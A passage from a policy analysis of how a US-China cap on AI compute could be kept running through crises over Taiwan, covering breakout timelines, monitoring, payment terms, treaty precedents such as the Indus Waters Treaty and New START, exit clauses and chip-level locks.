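New START would have expired even without Russia's suspension, but the suspension gave Trump a reason to let the limits lapse and closed the commission where the two sides might have discussed what came next. The limits lasted almost six years after inspections stopped, nearly three of them under the suspension. This is encouraging for a compute cap because it suggests that Beijing could stop inspections over Taiwan and still keep to its quota. The precedent is weaker in one respect, because each country had around 4,000 warheads in all. A few dozen too many on Russian missiles would have changed very little, so Washington could tolerate not knowing whether they were there.

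### Time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rivals that agree to pause frontier AI development and asks how long each could trust the other without information about its AI programme. This is a single preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its figures describe an invented scenario, so the mechanism matters more than the dates.

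Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb as it catches up, and must cover the last part through its own research alone. In Gan's scenario, it therefore takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

Suppose both countries now pause. Their models stay as they are, but they keep adding chips to their data centres, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly broke the pause on the first day, it would match the leader's frozen models in 12 months. If it waited a year before cheating, it would start with four times as much compute and need only 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.7 months. The leader's time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme would therefore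 more than halve in two years, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

Whether cheating pays depends on the odds of discovery. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If the other side finds out in time and restarts, both are back in a race, which is worth 1.0. With a chance p of discovery in time, cheating is worth

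p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

and this equals 2.5 when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At the start of the pause inspectors have 12 months to reach those odds, so a system that would uncover a secret programme once in 31 months on average is good enough. Later they have less time, and the same odds require more monitoring, which costs more. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Below a response time of 6.9 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than that, and both would refuse to pay for it. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, which is how long cooperation can last in the main example.

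Gan then changes one input at a time. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and verify it, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable, and cooperation can last through month 25.5. If monitoring instead costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. Adding the safety research to the cheaper monitoring would not move that date, because the model's range ends when a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation fails from the first day.

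These dates, including month 18.9, are too fragile to plan around, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring and did not estimate them. The main example also fixes the response time to the leader's own cheating at 12 months, and if that shrinks too, the date can fall to month 12.4. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the assumed cost of monitoring. The game also counts the follower overtaking the frozen models as a decisive loss, although in Gan's own simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule. When Gan replaces the chosen risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones from the simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The time to respond shrinks in all of these versions.

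A cap on total compute has an advantage over Gan's pause. Growing stocks of chips shorten the follower's catch-up time, but under the example bargain China would hold 40 units in the third year, the same as in the first. Better algorithms could still speed up a secret programme, but nothing else would shorten the time to respond. If China suspended the limit, its stock of chips would also start growing again.

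Gan does not consider a temporary halt to inspections, but the same arithmetic applies. A country that starts cheating on the day the inspectors leave runs no risk of discovery until they return, so each month of their absence leaves one month less to respond. At the start of Gan's pause, the time to respond is 12 months and must not fall below 6.9, so inspectors could be absent for about five months. A year into the pause, they could be absent for about seven weeks. Of the channels that Beijing closed in August 2022 and later reopened, only the formal climate talks resumed within five months.

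This assumes that Washington learns nothing new while the inspectors are away and doesn't respond to their absence. It could instead treat their departure as a breach and restart its own programme at once, but it would then be ending the pause over what might be a symbolic protest against a visit to Taipei.

### Seven months to 60 units

If China in the example bargain holds its full 40 units when it sends the inspectors home, then adds 3 units a month while the United States stays at 60, it would close the 20-unit gap in about 7 months and then pass the American quota. The assumed rate of 3 units a month would nearly double China's compute in the first year, whereas in Gan, compute doubles every six months.

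China might not be able to start so quickly, since the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build. The fastest planned site of a gigawatt, the power output of a large nuclear reactor, is due to take 12 months, according to Finke. If China first had to spend four months building a new site, it would pass 60 units in month 11. But a government that expected to leave the agreement could put up the buildings beforehand, since a limit on chips would not prevent it from building empty halls and connecting them to power.

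The United States could also slow China down by cutting off the computing capacity it rents from data centres abroad, and could do so on the first day. The Institute for Progress's forecast would imply that this capacity makes up about 13 of China's 40 units. The table shows how many months China would need to pass 60 units under each condition.

| Units China adds each month | Building starts to pay off at once | First new site takes 4 months | First new site takes 4 months, and China loses 13 rented units |
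|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 37 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

The channels that Beijing closed in August 2022 took 3 to 25 months to reopen. Climate and drug cooperation resumed after 15 months. If China added 3 units a month, with a four-month delay, it would hold 73 units after an interruption of that length. A 20-month interruption, like the one in the maritime safety talks, would take it to 88.

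Washington would have to decide what to do long before China passed 60. If its own new sites also took four months to build, and it wanted them ready in case China drew level in month 7, it would have to start building before the end of month 3. Even the formal climate talks, the first suspended channel to reopen, stayed closed for a little over three months.

Passing 60 units would not by itself put China ahead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, training a new model takes months, and the United States would presumably keep building too. The more likely danger is that Washington starts to build because China might be building, and Beijing sees the construction and concludes that the cap no longer holds. Analysts cited in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* feared something similar for nuclear weapons,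 with each side adding more because it assumes the worst about the other. But nuclear forces grow slowly, and experts in the same article expected each country to need a couple of years to deploy hundreds more warheads. Fifty extra warheads would put a country about 3 percent over the old limit, while China, adding 3 units a month, would be 3 percent over its quota in 12 days.

Restarting the cap would also be harder than restarting talks. If China had reached 73 units, it would have to switch off 33 of them, nearly half, to return to its old quota. It would want something in return, and might ask for a larger quota, a higher payment, or for Washington to hold back an arms package. Inspectors would have to count everything again, because records from before the interruption would no longer show where the chips were. The State Department similarly complained that, without regular declarations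 from Russia, it had no baseline for judging whether Moscow was complying.

### Watching from outside

Washington could still watch China with satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means and which don't require Beijing's permission. For New START, the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, German and Russian experts, judged that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and heavy bombers this way with fairly high confidence. Confidence in the number of warheads would fall over time, because satellite photographs of a silo don't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Under the treaty, Russian officers had to declare the number on each missile at a base, and American inspectors then chose one missile to check.

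Large data centres, like missile silos, are easy to see. A gigawatt site needs a substation, cooling equipment and a year of construction, so analysts would notice it in satellite photographs long before the first chip arrived. If China could break out of the cap only by building sites of that size, Washington could do without inspectors for several months.

Satellite images would not show the chips inside a hall. They could not show whether the hall is half empty or full, whether the operator has replaced old processors with better ones, or whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that even power measurements would probably not distinguish training from answering questions if a government were trying to disguise the work.

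Satellites might also miss small sites. A data centre with 5,000 chips like the H100 would draw roughly 7 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the site could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues proposed in a little over two days, and match the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about nine. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards and not to count on finding secret data centres. Barnett adds that states may refuse to open military data centres, or may stockpile chips before an agreement starts. Both problems would be difficult for inspectors to deal with even when relations were good, and more difficult to deal with by satellite.

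Tracking chips from the factory would partly survive a suspension. TSMC's records would still show how many processors it had made and for whom, because the company does not answer to Beijing. The same information would not be available from SMIC, and in a dispute over Taiwan Washington would most want to watch the Chinese factories. Chips that report their own location could keep doing so after the inspectors had gone, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. Barnett observes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret programme might also be detected when well-known scientists stopped attending conferences.

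If all this caught two of every three units China added, hidden growth would fall from 3 units a month to 1, and China would need 20 months to pass 60 units unseen. That is longer than most of the interruptions that followed Pelosi's visit. The two-thirds figure is a guess, and nobody has tested national technical means against a state that was trying to hide compute. They would probably be good enough to rule out a large breach, which is the standard Washington settled for with Russia. Finding one secret training run in time to respond is harder, and Washington would need the inspectors back to do it.

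## Terms meant to keep a bargain running through a crisis

A clause can change what a government loses by sending inspectors home, as Beijing might, or withholding money, as Washington might. It can also change how long the other side has to react, but it can't prevent either step. Negotiators have used or proposed several such terms. Most make one side safer by leaving the other more exposed, but exposure can also keep a deal in place.

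### Exchanging hostages

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the American economist Oliver Williamson asked how companies can trust each other with investments that pay off only if the other keeps its word. A parts maker might build a machine that can serve only one customer and becomes worthless if that customer cancels. The parts maker can protect itself by holding something of the customer's, which it keeps if the order is canceled. Williamson called this a hostage. If the hostage is valuable enough, the customer will cancel only when it no longer needs the parts. The word has a different meaning here than in "hostage risk", because the owner hands the hostage over willingly to make its promise believable.

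The parts maker may now be tempted to find an excuse to end the deal and keep the hostage. Williamson's remedy was to choose a hostage that is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. In his example, a king who has to send away one of two daughters he loves equally should send the ugly one, because nobody will want to keep her. Both sides can also put something at risk at the same time, which Williamson thought might explain why rival oil companies supply petrol to each other's filling stations.

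The example bargain does badly by these standards. If it breaks down, Washington keeps $2 billion a month, so it is holding a hostage it would like to keep. The exposure is also unequal, because China would lose its surplus of $500 million a month while Washington would lose its net gain of $1 billion. This gives Beijing the stronger position in a dispute.

The two gains add up to $1.5 billion a month, and a monthly payment of $2.25 billion would split them evenly, at $750 million each. If Beijing again values each dollar of harm to Washington at 25 cents, and China exceeds its quota as soon as it suspends the cap, then under the decision rule used earlier a year's suspension would benefit Beijing only if it valued the signal at more than $6.75 billion, up from $3 billion. The higher payment would cost Washington an extra $3 billion a year. Negotiators could only guess at the even split,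 since each government would hide its figures, but if an American team bargained the price down to the lowest China would accept, China would be more willing to suspend the cap.

### Paying early or on fixed dates

Beijing would want protection in case Congress lost patience and cut off payments. Washington could provide it by paying a year's $24 billion in advance, but China would then have little to lose that year by suspending the cap. Under monthly payments, a 12-month suspension in which China exceeded its quota after four months would cost it $12 billion. With advance payment, China would gain $12 billion, because it would keep the $24 billion and save $1.5 billion a month for eight months. Washington would presumably refuse to pay for the following year, so the only remaining deterrent would be the loss of the later surplus, $6 billion a year.

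Paying in arrears does the reverse. If Washington paid the full $24 billion every 31 December, China would be owed $18 billion by the end of September and would think hard before suspending cooperation over an autumn arms sale. But Washington would then have a $24 billion incentive to find a Chinese violation in December.

Fixed instalments are a compromise. Washington would owe a set sum on set dates whatever the state of relations, and could stop paying only if China broke the cap. With quarterly instalments, China would never have received more than three months' payments in advance.

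This works for cash, but much of the example payment is not cash. Chinese exporters benefit from a tariff cut only as their goods clear American ports, so Washington cannot provide that benefit in advance. It could deliver chips early, but China would then have them if it broke out of the agreement. In the earlier example, Washington could pay only the joint fund's $400 million a month on a fixed date.

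### The Indus Waters Treaty

India once made fixed payments to its rival Pakistan through a third party, and it faced pressure to stop them just after a war. The 1947 partition of British India had divided the canals of the Indus river system. India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960, after nine years of talks with the World Bank's help. India got the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, apart from some limited uses that India kept. Pakistan then had to build dams and canals to bring western water to fields that the eastern rivers had irrigated, and India agreed to contribute £62,060,000 towards this work in ten equal yearly instalments. The treaty did not let India deduct other debts that it believed Pakistan owed.

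India paid the money into the Indus Basin Development Fund, which the World Bank ran. The Bank and six governments put in most of the rest. They did so partly to promote "peace and stability" in the region, according to the fund agreement in Australia's Federal Register of Legislation (1960). The copy of the agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series also records that the promise of money had influenced Pakistan's decision to sign. Much of the money was therefore a side payment, and outsiders supplied most of it.

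In August and September 1965 India and Pakistan fought a war over Kashmir. India's sixth instalment to Pakistan under the Indus Waters Treaty was due on 1 November, less than six weeks after the ceasefire, while each army still held some of the other's territory. India paid it, and on 10 November members of its parliament demanded to know why.

The irrigation minister, K. L. Rao, answered in the lower house that the money went to the World Bank's fund, not to Pakistan's government (Lok Sabha, 1965). He said the Bank supervised the contracts and paid the contractors directly, and that nearly 80 percent of the contractors were foreign. Members suspected that Pakistan had used the fund to build the Ichhogil Canal, a defensive line near Lahore, and the pillboxes along it. Rao replied that Pakistan had paid for the canal itself and finished it before the treaty, and that the pillboxes had cost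 at most a million rupees, and one member asked whether he was defending Pakistan.

The chief minister of the Indian state of Punjab, which was short of rain that year, also wanted to stop the water. The government's answer is recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Stoppage of Water Supply to Pakistan Under Indus Waters Treaty* (1965), from India's upper house. The government called the treaty in effect a pact between India, Pakistan and the World Bank, and said that honouring it would speed up India's own use of the eastern rivers. India would get all of that water only after a transition period, due to end in 1970, in which Pakistan was to finish its new canals. If India had stopped its payments under the treaty, it might have delayed its full use of those rivers.

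This is decent evidence for using both fixed instalments and a third party, but it doesn't show that payments would continue during a war, since the fighting had stopped. Because the World Bank was involved, a minister could deny that he was paying an enemy, and stopping would have offended a lender that India needed. The United States does not need World Bank loans, so a third party would have less influence over it.

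India's instalments were due to end in 1969. The treaty continued without them through another war in 1971 and several later crises, and a World Bank fact sheet (2018) still described it as having survived conflict. Then, on 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. India stopped the regular exchange of river data, and when it warned Pakistan of floods that August, it did so through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commission.

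The Indus Waters Treaty has no clause that allows suspension. *From Indus Vision to Institutional Failure*, published by the Pakistani research centre CRSS, argues that India cannot suspend a treaty without a unilateral exit clause, especially one whose works other countries paid for with grants. That is a reasonable legal argument, but nobody could make India resume. By then the World Bank handled only the logistics and costs of the treaty's dispute procedures, according to The Express Tribune. The old payments had not earned much gratitude either. An article by Saxena on the website of India's embassy in Algiers discusses them under the heading "Paying to Give Away Water".

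India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty for a reason unrelated to rivers, just as Beijing suspended climate and drug cooperation for reasons unrelated to either. The World Bank was most useful while it held money. A compute bargain would have an advantage here, because China would give up compute every month and the payments would continue indefinitely.

### Who would hold the money

In the example bargain, Washington might deposit six months of payments, $12 billion, with a third party and top up the deposit every month. If Washington stopped paying, China would still receive $2 billion a month for half a year and could afford to stay within its quota while the two sides talked. Six months is longer than the formal climate talks stayed closed after Pelosi's visit, but much shorter than the 15 to 25 months the other channels took to reopen.

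If China broke the cap, the holder would stop paying, and the agreement would have to specify what happened to the $12 billion. If the holder kept the money until China returned to compliance, Beijing would lose only the interest, about $480 million over a year at 4 percent. If the money went back to Washington, Washington would profit from a breakdown. It would be better to give it to some cause that neither government cares much about, which would make it a hostage of the kind Williamson recommended.

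Neither Washington nor Beijing would easily accept a holder. The World Bank's president is by custom an American, and the United States has about 16 percent of the votes. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is based in Beijing, and China has about 26 percent of the votes there. Any bank that deals in dollars also has to worry about American sanctions.

A more recent case suggests that this worry is justified. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the Biden administration let $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, where Iran could spend it on food and medicine. On 7 October Hamas, which Iran had long supported, attacked Israel. Members of Congress from both parties demanded that the administration freeze the money again, and within a week American officials told them that Iran would not get it for now. This happened even though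 the money was Iran's own and American intelligence had not found that Iran directed the attack. The pressure to freeze a deposit for China could be stronger, because the money would be American and the crisis might involve Chinese ships.

### Paying in chips and models

Including tariff cuts and a joint fund in a chip deal would involve trade officials, farm-state senators and annual budgets. Washington could avoid this by offering only AI-related benefits.

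The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a rough precedent. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. In return, the United States and Britain promised, among other things, not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan gave up ships in exchange for security, so the bargain didn't involve an unrelated issue. The unequal quotas lasted until the end of 1936.

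Aarne and Petrie describe how a country could share its best AI models without losing control of them. The models would run on chips inside the other country, and locked hardware would stop anyone from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The owner could also give up the power to take the models back. If Washington did this as part of a bargain, it could not cut off the other country's access during a quarrel.

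An agreement with fewer parts would be less likely to lose one. If each part has a 5 percent yearly risk of failing, as assumed earlier, a cap with one concession attached would have about a 10 percent chance of losing a part each year, compared with 19 percent for a cap with three. But the cap could not survive the loss of its only concession, so a single dispute about chips, the subject the two governments argue about most, could end the whole agreement.

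The benefits that AI alone can offer China may also be too small to keep it in the agreement during a crisis. A limit of 40 units restricts how many chips China can use, however many licences Washington offers. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, so Beijing may value a licence less than American officials do. Most of the chips would also come from Taiwan, so a blockade would stop deliveries even if Washington had not decided to withhold them.

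### Grounds for leaving, and notice

START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Under the same wording in a compute cap, Beijing could not properly leave over an arms sale or a Speaker's visit, since neither has much to do with computing. Some events involving Taiwan could still qualify, however. Fighting around the island would cut the supply of chips, which is certainly related to compute, as are American export controls.

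The leaving state judges for itself whether the events qualify. When President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, his reason concerned the treaty's subject, since he wanted to build missile defences. North Korea, by contrast, cited hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It also claimed that it owed only one day's notice, because it had halted an earlier withdrawal in 1993 one day before it took effect.

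Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, which is how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up and the members need time to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

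Scher and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a member will leave in order to race. Under their draft, a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After that, other states could still attack its AI projects if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

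| Agreement | Grounds for leaving | Notice | What the leaving state must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None needed, but not before the end of 1936 | 2 years | Nothing |
| START, 1991 | Extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject | 6 months | Nothing |
| New START, 2010 | The same | 3 months | Nothing |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | The same, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends | 12 months | Nothing |
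| Finke's proposal | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Nothing |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject | 12 months | Give up or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

In the example bargain, four months' notice would cost Washington $8 billion if payments continued. In return, China would stay at 40 units while the United States built new sites, which could be ready on the day China was free to expand. Washington would therefore not have to start building every time it became worried.

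The draft's terms would be harder to enforce against China. A government that had to surrender all 40 units to withdraw formally would never do so. It would remain a member in name and stop complying, which would give less warning than a formal withdrawal would. Threatening to attack would not make up for this weakness against a nuclear power, and it could make a crisis over Taiwan worse. The draft forbids states to use such attacks as a pretext for taking territory, but Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory.

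Neither notice period would apply to a suspension, which is Beijing's usual response. Russia also suspended New START in 2023 instead of using its exit clause. International law offers some protection against suspension, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other things, the parties did not foresee the change. U.S. arms sales to Taiwan have gone on since 1979 and would be hard to call unforeseen. India nonetheless cited changed circumstances in its letter to Pakistan in April 2025.

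The drafters could close the gap by treating any long halt to inspections as notice of withdrawal. If a state kept inspectors out for 30 days, the four-month notice period would begin, and the other state would be free to build when it ended. But a protest over a visit to Taiwan could then start a countdown that neither government wanted. According to Gan's figures, four months would also be too long by the second year of a pause, when inspectors could safely be away for only about seven weeks.

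### Letting the meetings stop

Beijing often responds to a grievance by cancelling meetings, so the agreement could include meetings that Beijing can cancel without disrupting the main terms. There might be a yearly conference of ministers and a regular dialogue between experts, with a clause saying that quotas, declarations, monitoring and payments continue whether or not the meetings take place. Beijing could then publicly call off the conference after an arms sale to Taiwan, and the cap would stay in force.

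Much monitoring can continue without inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which collects more than a million pieces of encrypted data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 sensors and keeps more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment. Data centres could have cameras and seals too. Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips could have fast links within each group and slow links to everything else, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to train a large model across groups. This limit would remain after the inspectors left unless somebody rewired the hall, and a sealed camera would record the rewiring.

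If Beijing would not send the pictures during a dispute, it might still agree to keep them. Iran made a similar arrangement in February 2021, when it reduced the agency's access. The cameras went on filming, and Iran promised to hand over the recordings once Washington lifted its sanctions. Washington did not lift them, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Under a compute cap, sealed recordings would at least show what the chips did while the inspectors were away, which a count of chips cannot. Because the recordings would arrive late, they might deter cheating but could not give Washington time to respond.

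Any step that needs both governments' consent would stop in a dispute. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspicious site requires a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites at any time. Routine visits on a fixed schedule would be safer, since Beijing would have to refuse each one openly.

China could break a promise to keep sending data. It cancelled the maritime safety talks in 2022 although Washington considered them a treaty commitment. The payments could give it a financial reason to keep the promise. A third party could hold the money and release each month's $2 billion when that month's data arrived, whether or not the ministers had met. Beijing could then cancel a conference in protest without losing money, but switching off the cameras would cost it money the same month, without Congress having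 to vote.

None of this would be likely to last in a blockade. A declaration that lists every large data centre, with its location and power supply, would also help an enemy choose targets. When Vladimir Putin suspended New START, he objected on similar grounds to American inspections of bases that Ukrainian drones had attacked.

### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second, tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to enforce rules on its use, such as blocking any training run above an agreed size. The processor would accept new rules only if all the member states, or a large majority, had signed them cryptographically. Even if China sent every inspector home, its chips would still block the training of a banned model. China could get around the rules only by defeating the tamper protection or making new chips without it, and either would take time, giving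 the United States a chance to react.

This would protect Washington far better than Beijing. If Washington stopped paying, China would still be bound by its quota and would have lost its only means of retaliating within the agreement. Beijing would therefore want some control over American chips as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip should need to renew an operating licence periodically, so that either bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licences. Scher and colleagues mention letting each government permanently shut off the other's clusters. They also mention an option that needs no special chips, in which both governments move important data centres to third countries that could seize them.

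Chips that the other side can disable are excellent hostages in Williamson's sense. Disabling a chip costs its owner a lot, and the government that disables it cannot use it. With such chips, both sides also have something to lose at the same time.

In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of the race, a small change in the risk of catastrophe could decide whether governments stay in an agreement. Suppose each government values winning at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the one that breaks the agreement first has a 75 percent chance of winning. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, while staying in is worth 1. A slightly larger risk would therefore keep both sides in.

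During a blockade, winning might seem twice as good as the present balance. Cheating would then be worth 1.35 times as much as the present balance, and it would take a 33 percent risk of catastrophe to deter it. If hardware cut the first mover's chance of winning to 50 percent, cheating would be worth only 0.9 times as much, and the agreement would hold even during a blockade.

The hardware might instead make cheating more rewarding. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state which secretly learned to break the locks would be the only one free of the rules, and its rival would need longer to unlock its own chips than to abandon an ordinary agreement. They therefore think an agreement that only verifies conduct would probably be more stable than one that enforces rules. Because the devices might also contain backdoors, they suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, which would give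 about a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 rigged ones.

A shutdown switch would also add a new weapon to a crisis over Taiwan. By the time of a blockade, AI might be running banks, ports and parts of both armed forces. A government that expected the other to use the switch would want to use it first. The United States, with 60 units to China's 40, would lose more from a mutual shutdown, so the two sides would not have equal reason for restraint.

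Some designs would be less alarming. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always be allowed to run approved models and small jobs, so that a veto would stop new training but hospitals could keep using AI. The two governments could also share control with a neutral body, and chips would need licences from any two of the three. Neither government could then switch off the other's chips on its own, though Beijing would have to trust the neutral body not to side with Washington.

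Beijing has already shown that it distrusts such devices. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking the location of exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The two governments might overcome this suspicion if they built the locks together, but in 2024 most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed still needed years of research. They did think one version of the second processor could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years.

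### What Beijing and Congress would sign

Beijing would find it very hard to accept a sentence saying that the cap continues whatever happens over Taiwan. Xi calls the one-China principle the political foundation of the relationship, and within China the sentence would look like permission for Washington to sell weapons to Taiwan. Chinese negotiators would at least demand something in exchange, probably a line in the preamble about China's core interests. Washington has avoided such language since 2011.

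It would be easier to leave Taiwan unnamed. START's withdrawal clause refers to events related to the treaty's subject matter, and the same wording would separate the cap from arms sales. China has accepted this wording in the Biological Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1984, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1992, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty six months before the F-16 sale to Taiwan and did not withdraw over the sale. But that treaty lets China keep its nuclear weapons, so staying in it demanded little of it. A quota of 40 units would be a heavier burden, and a promise that doesn't mention Taiwan is easier to reinterpret.

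Congress can commit money for a long time to recipients it likes. In 2024 it approved about $7 billion over 20 years for three Pacific island states that let Washington keep other countries' forces out of their waters. It would be far less generous to China, and the treatment of Iran's $6 billion shows how it might behave in an emergency. Payments would be harder to stop if they continued until Congress passed a law to end them, instead of needing a vote every year. The president could veto that law, and opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

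Congress would have little reason to stop paying over an arms sale or a visit, because Washington would have caused the dispute. It might still stop if Beijing responded by firing missiles, as it did in 2022. In a blockade, Congress would almost certainly stop the payments, whatever the agreement's terms. The agreement could let payments lapse when either side used force outside its own borders, but Beijing would argue that this clause does not cover Taiwan, which it considers part of China.

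The ratings in the table are judgments, since only the payment terms and the exit clauses have anything like a track record.

| Remedy | Arms sale to Taiwan | High-level visit | Blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Harmful: Beijing could suspend the cap soon after being paid | Harmful: the same | Harmful: China would keep the money |
| Fixed instalments | Some help: China need not fear a cut-off | Some help, unless Beijing's reaction angers Congress | None: Washington would stop paying |
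| Payment through a third party | Useful: China's loss would be automatic | Useful: also covers a short American cut-off | Little: Washington would press the holder to freeze the money |
| Payment only in AI | Some help: keeps tariffs out of the quarrel | Some help: the same | None: the chips could not leave Taiwan |
| Exit only for related events, with notice | Useful against withdrawal, not against suspension | Useful against withdrawal, not against suspension | Little: Beijing could say the crisis concerned chips |
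| Limits and data continue without meetings | Very useful: Beijing could cancel a conference | Very useful: the same | Little: data on sites would help an attacker |
| Limits in the hardware | Useful: no breakout during a protest | Useful: the same | Uncertain: slows a breakout, but a shutdown switch invites first use |
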